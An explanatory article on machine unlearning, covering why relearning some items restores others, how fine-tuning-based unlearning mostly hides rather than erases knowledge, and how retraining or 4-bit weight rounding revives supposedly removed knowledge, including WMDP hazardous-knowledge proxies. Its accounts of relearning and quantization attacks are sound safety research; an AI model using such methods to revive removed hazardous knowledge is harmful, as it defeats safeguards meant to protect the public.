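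## Why can relearning a few items bring back others?

Relearning a few items can bring back others because a network stores them all in the same weights. A disturbance to those weights harms many items at once, so correcting it for some of them can partly correct it for the rest. Relearning some items tends to improve the others if the weights have drifted randomly, but tends to make them worse if the weights have shrunk uniformly.

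### Faster the second time

People usually relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material. Psychologists call the difference "savings" and have measured it since Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 experiments. Savings can reveal memories that tests of recall and recognition miss.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Zhou taught the model invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium, then trained it on a stream of other facts until it had partly forgotten the first ones. In a comparison run, the model saw the same names and answers but never the facts that joined them. Relearning a partly forgotten fact took about 0.7 fewer training steps than learning a comparison fact. A completely new fact took nearly 4 steps, so the saving was about 18%.

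In a third run the model learned a wrong answer to the same question, and this gave it no detectable head start, so practice with the question alone doesn't seem to explain the saving. The learned facts started slightly ahead because the forgetting was incomplete, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this. *Lost but not erased* (2026) also describes faster relearning in speech models, for a language they had learned first and later lost.

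### Ten items out of a hundred

Savings concern the same item learned twice, but Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found that relearning some items can also improve memory of others that aren't rehearsed. They trained a small network on 100 random pairs of input and output patterns until it had learned them perfectly. Training on 5 new pairs then damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same happened even when they retrained only 10.

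The pairs were random, so the 10 contained no information about the other 90. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each pair depends on many weights, and retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values.

They calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network, with no units between input and output. If $\theta$ is the angle between the directions in which pairs $A$ and $B$ push the weights, then for a small step of fixed length,

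$$\frac{\text{gain on } B \text{ from training on } A}{\text{gain on } B \text{ from training on } B} = \cos\theta$$

With random inputs of 0 and 1, and random noise in the weights, the cosine averages 0.25. Retraining on 50 pairs gives each neglected pair 50 pushes of size 0.25, for a total of 12.5. Each retrained pair gets one full push of its own and 49 of size 0.25, for a total of 13.25. The neglected pairs should therefore improve 94% as much as the retrained ones. With 10 retrained pairs, the same calculation gives 77%. These figures apply only to the start of retraining, and the effect fades as retraining continues.

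Hinton and Plaut gave every connection two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decayed to zero. The fast weights could temporarily cancel the damage from newer learning and restore the old memories. The newer memories returned once the fast weights had decayed. But their analysis works equally well with a single weight per connection.

Even training on unrelated items can briefly improve performance on old ones. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, used a network of the same size and also damaged its memory of 100 old pairs by training it on 5 new ones. They then trained it on another 5 new pairs, and repeated the experiment with different sets for 380 runs. After one pass through the last 5 pairs, performance on the old 100 had improved in 63.4% of runs. By the sixth pass, it was better than before this last training in fewer than half. When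 they damaged the memory with random noise instead, performance improved in 65.3% of runs after one pass and was still better in more than half after 50 passes.

Relearning a few items can bring back others because it can first move the network's weights closer to the old solution. The weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. With thousands of dimensions, a random displacement from the old solution is almost at right angles to the direction of any particular new solution. The old solution, the displaced weights and the new solution then form a triangle with its right angle at the old solution. A straight path from the displaced weights to the new solution first approaches the old solution, then moves away from it. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, which is probably why Harvey and Stone found a weaker effect than this picture predicts. They also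 counted only how many runs improved, not by how much.

### Half the drift, half the error

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that relearning part of a set of items should help the rest in a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. They call this benefit "free-lunch learning".

Their network has $n$ weights and learns two sets of random associations, $A_1$ with $n_1$ members and $A_2$ with $n_2$, where $n_1 + n_2$ is at most $n$. Each association pairs an input $x$ with a target output $d$, and the network has learned it when its weights $w$ satisfy $w \cdot x = d$. Training finds weights $w_0$ that satisfy all of these equations. They model forgetting by adding a drift $v$ in a random direction to $w_0$, which gives each association a squared error of $(v \cdot x)^2$.

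With only two weights and one association in each set, each requirement is a line in a plane, and $w_0$ is the point where the lines cross. Drift moves the weights to a random point on a circle around $w_0$. Relearning $A_2$ then moves them to the nearest point on the $A_2$ line. For randomly chosen lines, this also brings them closer to the $A_1$ line 68% of the time.

In larger networks, relearning $A_2$ moves the weights only along the input patterns in $A_2$. It removes the part of the drift that lies in those $n_2$ directions and leaves the rest. Since the drift was random, each direction holds an equal share of its squared length on average, so

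$$\mathrm{E}\,\|v_{\text{after}}\|^2 = \left(1 - \frac{n_2}{n}\right)\|v\|^2$$

The input patterns in $A_1$ are unrelated to those in $A_2$, so the expected error on $A_1$ falls in the same proportion. Stone and Jupp's formula for the average fall per association is

$$\frac{n_2}{n^2}\,\mathrm{E}\,\|x\|^2\,\|v\|^2$$

They simulated a network with 100 weights, 50 associations in each set, a drift of length 1 and inputs whose average squared length was 100. Before relearning, the expected error on each $A_1$ association is $100 \times 1/100 = 1$. By the formula, relearning the other set should reduce this error by $50/100^2 \times 100 \times 1 = 0.5$, and the average reduction over 1,000 simulated runs was about 0.5. Relearning 50 associations therefore halves both the drift's squared length and the expected error on the 50 that the network did not relearn.

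Stone and Jupp prove that relearning $A_2$ is more likely than not to help $A_1$ in a network of any size. For this network, their lower bound on the probability is above 90%, and the bound approaches 1 as networks grow, provided both sets grow in proportion.

But halving the error may not be enough to make a memory usable. If the drift were ten times as long, the error would fall from 100 to 50, and the network would still get most $A_1$ associations badly wrong. Spare weights also reduce the benefit. Relearning 90 associations lowers the expected error on each of the others by 0.90 in a network with 100 weights, but by only 0.09 in one with 1,000, because most of the drift then lies in directions that relearning doesn't correct.

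In a related experiment, people learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, relearning some of the positions improved their memory of the others. Learning a new set of positions helped less, as Stone and Jupp's theory predicts. But some studies have not found the effect, and showing people part of a list they have learned can make the rest harder to recall.

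### When the weights shrink instead

The result reverses if forgetting shrinks every weight towards zero by the same proportion. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008), the weights after forgetting are $r w_0$, for example with $r = 0.8$. Relearning $A_2$ then increases the expected error on $A_1$. In the network with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations, the error per association in $A_1$ averaged $(1-r)^2$ before relearning and about twice that afterwards.

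An example with $r = 0.5$ shows why. Suppose the correct output for an $A_1$ association is 1. This output is the sum of two contributions, one from the part of the weights that $A_2$ determines and one from everything else. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are unrelated, so the first contribution is as likely to hurt as to help. Say it is either $+1$ or $-1$. To make the total right, training must have set the second contribution to 0 or 2, respectively.

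| Contributions after training | Output after shrinking | Output after relearning $A_2$ | Error before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ and $0$ | $0.5 + 0 = 0.5$ | $1 + 0 = 1$ | 0.25, then 0 |
| $-1$ and $2$ | $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ | $-1 + 1 = 0$ | 0.25, then 1 |

The average error rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Shrinking kept the two contributions in proportion, but relearning $A_2$ restores only the first, so they no longer balance. Random drift has no such balance, so removing part of it generally helps.

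Real forgetting may involve both. If a network's weights shrink and also drift independently, the two effects add, and the expected improvement per $A_1$ association in this network is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2 - (1-r)^2$$

Relearning therefore helps when the squared drift exceeds about twice $(1-r)^2$. Bounded synapses probably fall between pure decay and pure random drift, since later memories both weaken an old trace and add noise to it. Stone and Jupp note that researchers don't know whether forgetting in the brain comes mainly from decay or from random fluctuations.

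*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that deliberately combines shrinking and noise by repeatedly blending a network's weights with random ones to slow relearning. Enough blending would leave only random weights. This would prevent any unlearned knowledge from being revived, but it would also destroy the network's useful knowledge, so the method has to balance blending against other aims.

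### From linear networks to language models

These theorems suggest why knowledge might return to an unlearned language model, but they prove nothing about language models, which are not linear. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved models' weights in a straight line from their original values to their unlearned ones. The models behaved almost as before for much of the way, and showed strong forgetting only beyond a certain point.

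Unlearning also moves the weights in a chosen direction. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, the unintended damage is concentrated on retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones, whereas random drift would spread it widely.

Changing the weights in a chosen direction, rather than at random, need not prevent recovery and can even make it easier. Suppose unlearning changes the weights of the 100-weight linear network by adding or subtracting the same small multiple of each of the 100 input patterns. Relearning 50 associations would then reduce the expected error on the others to about a quarter, compared with a half after random drift. But if unlearning left the network's answers on a retain set exactly right, training on that set would change nothing, because there would be no error to correct.

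Network size is another problem for the drift theorem. Relearning 1,000 random items in a network with a billion weights would remove only a millionth of a random drift's squared length. If relearning a few items restores many others in a language model, this is probably because the items depend on the weights in similar ways. One example is the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found, which hid many old facts at once.

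Hinton and Plaut's cosine has a more general form that applies to nonlinear networks too, as long as the training step is small. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the errors on two sets of data, meaning the directions in weight space that increase each error fastest, a training step of size $\eta$ on $A$ changes the error on $B$ by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

*Confess What You Know* (2026) uses the same approximation, with the sign reversed, to estimate how unlearning one set of data affects another. Training on $A$ helps $B$ if their gradients point in similar directions, even if they are about different topics. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that training on sentences structured like the forgotten ones restored more of the forgotten material than training on sentences about the same subject.

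In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in networks small enough to inspect. Each network learned several logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and then unlearned one of them. They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method trains it to do better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to copy the old one without showing it the clause.

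| Method | Runs where training on other clauses revived the erased one | Median passes needed, other clauses | Median passes needed, erased clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 37 | 7 |
| Task vector | 83% | 14 | 10 |
| Distillation | 0% | none recovered | 17 |

Gradient ascent and the task vector had barely altered the pattern of weights that encoded the clause, while the distilled network had a quite different pattern. During recovery, the weights moved almost exactly along the line they had followed during unlearning. On average, 91–100% of the length of the change lay along that line, compared with about 42% for a random change to four weights. Training on other clauses therefore reversed the unlearning rather than finding the old solution by chance.

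*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives the closest theory for language models. The theory separates the probability that a model gives a certain kind of answer from the relative probabilities of the answers within that kind. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 80% of the time, a wrong one 10% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. Unlearning might raise refusals to 99% but still leave the right answer eight times as likely as the wrong one. Any later training that made refusals rarer would then mostly bring back the right answer.

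To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained models to respond safely to harmful requests, reversed the training until the models were about as unsafe as before, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned in the second. Traces of the first round were also measurable before the second began. In one series of runs, a 2-billion-weight model with no safety training gave the tokens of the safe responses a geometric mean probability of 25%. After training and reversal, the probability was 32% if the first round had lasted 128 steps and 35% if it had lasted 1,024, although the models' behaviour had returned to its starting point.

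Huang and colleagues offer the theory only as a candidate explanation for relearning after unlearning. It assumes that the effect of training on one example on another stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, and it does not cover unlearning methods that work on a model's internal activity. It also applies only to knowledge learned through fine-tuning, whereas a language model usually learns hazardous knowledge in its original training.

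## What does unlearning by further training change inside a model?

Unlearning by further training changes how a model uses its knowledge much more than it changes the knowledge itself. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression, the lowest of its three levels. Tests of models' internals broadly support this, though some methods and settings go beyond suppression.

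### Forgetting some data and keeping the rest

Most methods train the model to minimise a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss is high while the model still shows what it is meant to forget. The retain loss is high if the model gets worse on the retain set or, in another version, if its predictions there move away from the original model's. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a benchmark where unlearning without a retain loss destroyed nearly all of a model's general usefulness, while unlearning with one reduced it by 18%.

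Gradient ascent is the simplest forget loss. It reverses ordinary training by minimising $\log \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the text in the forget set. It pushes down the score of each correct token with a force proportional to one minus that token's probability, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, whereas ordinary training slows down as the predictions improve. Since $\log \pi$ has no lowest value, training can go on damaging the model long after the text has become improbable.

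*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a forget loss, NPO, that fades as it succeeds:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for the same text, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = \pi/\pi_0$. With $\beta = 1$, the push starts at full strength, falls to 18% once the text is ten times less likely than it was originally, and to 2% once it is a hundred times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

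Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. At a chosen layer, the model represents each token $t$ as a long list of numbers, $h(t)$. The RMU forget loss is the squared distance

$$\|h(t) - c\,u\|^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. Training scrambles the model's activity on forget-set text by moving it towards this meaningless target, while the retain loss keeps activity on other text close to the original.

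### A stand-in for hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced RMU, presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. So that the test doesn't teach hazardous knowledge, its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it, and experts removed any questions they considered sensitive. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

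Li and colleagues applied CUT, an early form of their method, to a model called Zephyr-7B, and its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. CUT used the difference between the model's activity when told it was a novice in a subject and when told it was an expert, rather than a random direction. A model that guesses every answer gets 25% right. If it knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores $k + (1-k)/4$, so Zephyr-7B's scores correspond to knowing 54% of the answers before CUT and about 6% after.

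| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

General knowledge mostly survived, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. RMU can also fail on other models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) gave each model a single score from 0 to 1 that combined forgetting and general ability. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40 but made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B.

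WMDP does not measure whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. Li and colleagues point out that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They think a low-scoring model probably lacks the necessary knowledge. Both before and after unlearning, models scored about the same on 122 sensitive questions that the team kept private as on the public set. But a model that has the knowledge and can't use it may also score low.

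Li and colleagues tried to rule this out with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. That conclusion now looks too strong for methods of this kind, because when other researchers retrained an RMU model on part of the forget set, its score on the remaining cybersecurity questions nearly returned to the original level.

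### Hiding takes less change than erasing

The five-weight toy network shows why training might hide a fact instead of erasing it. Its weights start at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and it answers the full question when they add up to more than 3. The smallest change that stops it from answering lowers every weight by 0.2, which brings the sum down to 3. This change has a length of $0.2\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, while returning all the weights to 0 requires a change of length 2. After the smaller change, the four weights that held the answer are still at 80% of their original values, and a single lesson makes the network answer again.

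A retain set can make the change even more superficial. If the retain loss protects the first four weights because other facts depend on them, training can suppress the answer by lowering only the fifth weight, to −1.

Common training practice also favours small changes. Zhang and colleagues list peak learning rates of at most 0.00001 in three unlearning benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of an 8-billion-weight model. They argue that this is why rounding the weights can undo unlearning. Researchers often stop training early too. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) stopped once accuracy on the forget set had fallen to chance, and they chose the lowest learning rate that achieved this. This protects the model's other abilities, but it also produces close to the smallest change that passes the test.

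But a low learning rate doesn't by itself prevent deep changes. Yang and colleagues also used a rate of 0.00001 to teach a model the invented facts that it later had to unlearn.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a related argument using information theory. It divides a model into a backbone, which builds the internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Changing only the decoder can reduce the information in the output almost to zero without changing the information in the representations, which depends only on the backbone. This proves that knowledge can remain in a model when almost none of it appears in the output, but not that further training produces this result.

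### Coefficients in the last layers

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the effect of unlearning. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes one token at a time. The feed-forward part's output is a weighted sum,

$$m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + \dots + m_n v_n$$

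The value vectors $v_i$ are fixed once training ends, but the coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input. According to a widely held view, the value vectors store facts and the coefficients determine which facts the model uses.

Hong and colleagues made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each. They then restored one kind of component at a time from the original model, usually in five neighbouring layers, and scored how far the output returned to the original, with 1 meaning a full return.

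| What they restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention output, in late layers | above 0.4 |
| Coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention output together | above 0.9 at best |

They conclude that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it. But the top row of the table is weaker evidence than it appears, because restoring a value vector makes little difference if the coefficients still block it, however badly unlearning had damaged it. The coefficient result is more informative, because the unlearned model's own late value vectors work almost normally when they receive the original coefficients.

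Even so, the restored coefficients came from a model that still contained knowledge of the concepts, and they reflect everything that model had computed in its earlier layers. Some of the recovery may therefore come from knowledge that the experimenters reintroduced with the coefficients. The coefficients also depend on weights, and changing those weights could erase any part of the knowledge they hold.

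The smaller effect of attention fits *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which found that unlearned models attend less to the keywords that lead to the right answer. Emphasising those keywords in the question often brought the answer back.

Changing how a model retrieves knowledge is an imprecise way to hide one subject. Hong and colleagues tested four methods and found that the more a model's answers about the target concept changed, the more its answers to unrelated questions changed.

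### Units that inhibit the answer

Yang and colleagues examined individual units, which they call neurons, in Llama 3.2 3B. They estimated each unit's contribution to a correct answer as

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the unit's activity and $P$ is the probability of the answer. A positive $A$ means the unit supports the answer, and a negative $A$ means it inhibits it. Erasing a fact should weaken the supporting units. Hiding it could leave them alone and strengthen the inhibiting ones.

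For most methods, inhibition grew much more than support shrank. Yang and colleagues call the new inhibitors "spurious unlearning neurons". With gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, they appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine how much weight each token gets. Some supporting contributions even increased, often in the same layers.

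The same model's internal activity showed another sign of hidden knowledge. The researchers decoded this activity at each layer and compared the probabilities of the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. In a model without the knowledge, the right answer should be the more probable of the two about half the time, but in layers 18 to 27 of this model it was more probable only about 20% of the time. For that rate to fall so far below chance, the model must still have contained information about which answer was right.

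The contributions are less direct evidence because they estimate the effect of a very small change in a unit's activity, which may differ from the effect of switching the unit off. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis relies on a single attribution method. If switching off the inhibitors did not restore the answers, that would be strong evidence against their interpretation.

They also tested whether inhibition hides knowledge by adding a penalty for increased inhibition to gradient difference. If it does, this method, called SSIUU, should force training to remove more of the knowledge. The table shows how much models recovered when the researchers retrained them on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on the rest. The celebrity columns give accuracy on three-choice questions, and the last column gives overlap with the correct text.

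| Method | Celebrities, Llama | Celebrities, Qwen | Invented authors, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 27.8% | 45.4% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 42.1% | 88.0% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 23.3% | model collapsed |
| Training to refuse | 31.6% | 47.6% | 87.4% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 4.8% | 31.8% |

SSIUU did best in all three columns, which supports the idea that inhibition was hiding knowledge. But the celebrity forget set has only about 33 questions, so SSIUU's lead over NPO on Llama is about one question. The scores also cover only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. A model that knew nothing could still get up to a third of these right if retraining shuffled its guesses. Scores around 50% therefore point to hidden knowledge, but scores below 33% don't show whether any was left.

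### Large and small components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B on forget-set text and used principal component analysis to find the patterns across many units that varied most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. The dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, while the minor ones carry more of what is specific to each text.

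Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and later retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes to minor components were much harder to reverse. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that retraining reverses:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-a \sigma^2 T}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the component's variance, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $a$ is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change in one component, it should reverse only about 2% in a component with a hundredth of the variance. The formula assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights.

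Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the model's activity before computing the forget loss, so that training has to act on the minor ones. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward parts to stop producing their original output on forget-set text. They also combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant components from the training updates. They split the forget set 80/20 so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. After unlearning, they retrained each model on the larger part and tested it on the smaller one.

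| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. MCU alone barely improved RMU, and CIR accounted for most of the improvement in MLP Breaking. So avoiding the dominant components in the forget loss isn't enough, at least with RMU.

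A control experiment supports the distinction between large and small components. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 middle-ranking or random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, the retrained cybersecurity scores were 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. The number of directions also mattered. Removing only two for biology gave a retrained score of 36.7%, worse than leaving MCU out.

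The biology score of 26.4% after retraining is close to guessing, so the knowledge may really have been removed. Confirming this would require giving the same retraining to a model that had never learned the material. Xiao and colleagues tested recovery mainly through retraining, so their results provide little evidence about whether unusual prompts or rounding the weights could recover the knowledge.

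### How refusal training compares

Refusal training leaves varying amounts of knowledge intact, depending on how developers do it. Atil and colleagues cite evidence that turning a raw language model into an assistant hardly changes where it stores facts but considerably changes the internal directions associated with refusal. They also describe a study in which preference training made a model less toxic by teaching it to bypass the value vectors that promoted toxic language, without removing them.

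In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) directly compared refusal training with other methods, using a model with a billion weights that had learned facts about invented authors. To test an unlearned version, they copied its internal activity, one layer at a time, into the original model. If the original could still produce the right answer, the copied activity still contained the knowledge.

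They repeated this with a model that had never seen the facts and compared how much each transplant lowered the log-probability of the right answer. For each layer, their score is

$$\frac{\text{drop caused by the unlearned model's activity}}{\text{drop caused by the never-trained model's activity}}$$

They limit the ratio to the range from 0 to 1 and average it over the layers that encode the fact, giving more weight to layers that encode more of it. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the never-trained model. A cut-off of 0.77 best separated models that had learned the facts from models that hadn't. The table gives each method's scores at the settings that did best on other measures of forgetting, privacy and general usefulness.

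| Method | Depth score |
|---|---|
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| Training to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer | 0.69 |
| Training towards plausible alternative answers | 0.82 |

Teaching the model to say "I don't know" had the shallowest effect. In one such model, the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and every other kind of answer. Training the model to prefer "I don't know" over the right answer had about as deep an effect as RMU, perhaps because it also makes the right answer less likely. Yang and colleagues also used this kind of refusal training, yet their model recovered nearly everything about its invented authors after a little retraining.

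Training towards alternative answers passed the 0.77 cut-off. NPO also passed it when Lee and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, which increased its score by 0.2. This supports the view that unlearning tends to be shallow partly because the training is gentle.

These are some of the clearest signs that further training can remove knowledge. Among models that passed the cut-off and kept at least 80% of their general usefulness, one round of retraining on the forget set changed the depth score about as much as it did in the never-trained model. But the score is capped at 1, so a method that scrambles a model's activity more than necessary can also score 1. The score also measures only activity, so it can miss remnants in the weights that speed up relearning without affecting activity, as in the network that outputs $a \cdot b \cdot x$.

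Lee and colleagues' model had also learned its facts from fine-tuning on a small set of invented biographies. Hazardous knowledge that a model picked up from many different documents during its original training may be much harder to remove.

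## Does rounding an unlearned model's weights restore its knowledge?

Rounding can restore much of what an unlearned model seemed to have forgotten, but how much it restores depends heavily on the unlearning method. The clearest cases involve news articles and novels, in models rounded to 4 bits. Two newer methods for removing hazardous knowledge show almost no recovery, although their tests lack an important comparison.

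### From 21% to 83%

Zhang and colleagues gave the first detailed account of the effect in 2024 and revised it in 2025. They used two models with 7 billion weights each, one fine-tuned on a set of BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels. They unlearned this material with six methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with each of two retain losses. One retain loss continues training on the retain set, and the other keeps the model's predictions on that set fixed. They then rounded the weights of each resulting model to 8 bits and to 4 bits.

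With a retain loss, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The table shows one of the measures behind these averages. The models continued passages from the novels and were scored from 0 to 100 on overlap with the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
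| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, fixed predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, fixed predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference. On the news articles, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding restored about as much knowledge as plain 4-bit rounding did.

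The 83% seems to compare each rounded model with the rounded original. For example, the paper reports a rise from 13% to 89% for gradient ascent with fixed predictions, and 89% is the rounded model's score of 75.6 divided by the rounded original's 85.3. Measured against the unrounded original, the 89% would be 76%. Some of the overlap also doesn't come from training on the novels, since a model not trained on them scores about 14.

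The apparent exception, gradient ascent alone, had wrecked the model, which also scored 0 on questions about the retain set. NPO alone had wrecked its model too, but 4-bit rounding partly repaired the damage. On the news data, rounding raised the NPO model's score from 0 to 27.9 on retain-set questions and from 0 to 25.4 on forget-set questions. A rounded model that had never seen the articles scored 36.0 on the same forget-set questions, so the NPO model may have regained only its general ability to answer. RMU had also wrecked the model trained on the novels, but rounding raised that model's overlap score from 14.2 to 50.5, far above the score of a model without the knowledge.

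None of this material is hazardous, and the models had learned it by fine-tuning. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, warn that tests on knowledge inserted this way may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues also tested facts about famous people, which a model learns in pretraining. Before unlearning, the model scored 76.4 on questions about these people. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score from 27.6 to 49.3 after gradient ascent, from 36.1 to 42.7 after NPO, and from 25.7 to 47.3 after training to refuse. So rounding can also restore ordinary pretraining knowledge, though it did so only partly in these tests.

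### How rounding hides a small change

Plain rounding replaces each weight $w$ with

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is taken over a group of weights that share a grid. If the largest weight in the group is 0.16, the step $\Delta$ is 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.00125 at 8 bits.

Suppose unlearning increases a weight by 0.001. At 4 bits, the boundary between rounding to 0 and rounding to 0.02 is 0.01. A weight that moves from 0.005 to 0.006 rounds to 0 both times, so the change disappears. A weight that moves from 0.0095 to 0.0105 crosses the boundary, so its rounded value jumps from 0 to 0.02. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, the chance of crossing one is the size of the change divided by the step, which is 5% at 4 bits and 80% at 8 bits.

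Papers on the subject often use a simpler rule. Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed the whole step to show up after rounding, while Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, require half a step. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also uses half a step, and finds that under 1% of the changes made by two standard methods are that large. But a tiny change can cross a rounding boundary if the weight is already close to that boundary, and a change of half a step crosses only half the time. The half-step rule is right for a weight that starts exactly on an allowed value, as when a developer rounds a model before fine-tuning it.

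Mishra and Mehreen measured how many weights round to a different value after unlearning. They made a model unlearn news articles using gradient ascent and retain training, which changed the weights by only 0.00003 on average. It left 83% of them exactly as they were, possibly because bf16 storage had cancelled many small updates. When they fitted a separate grid to each weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the rounded unlearned model has nearly the same knowledge as the rounded original because the two are nearly identical.

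That account is probably incomplete. In the same measurements, 99% of the weights also kept their 8-bit values, yet 8-bit rounding restored almost nothing in the tests on the novels, though the grids in those tests may have been finer. The few weights that do cross a boundary also move much further than unlearning moved them. In the example above, 5% of the weights jump by 0.02, which averages 0.001 per weight, exactly the change before rounding. Like stochastic rounding, this preserves the average change but concentrates it in a few weights.

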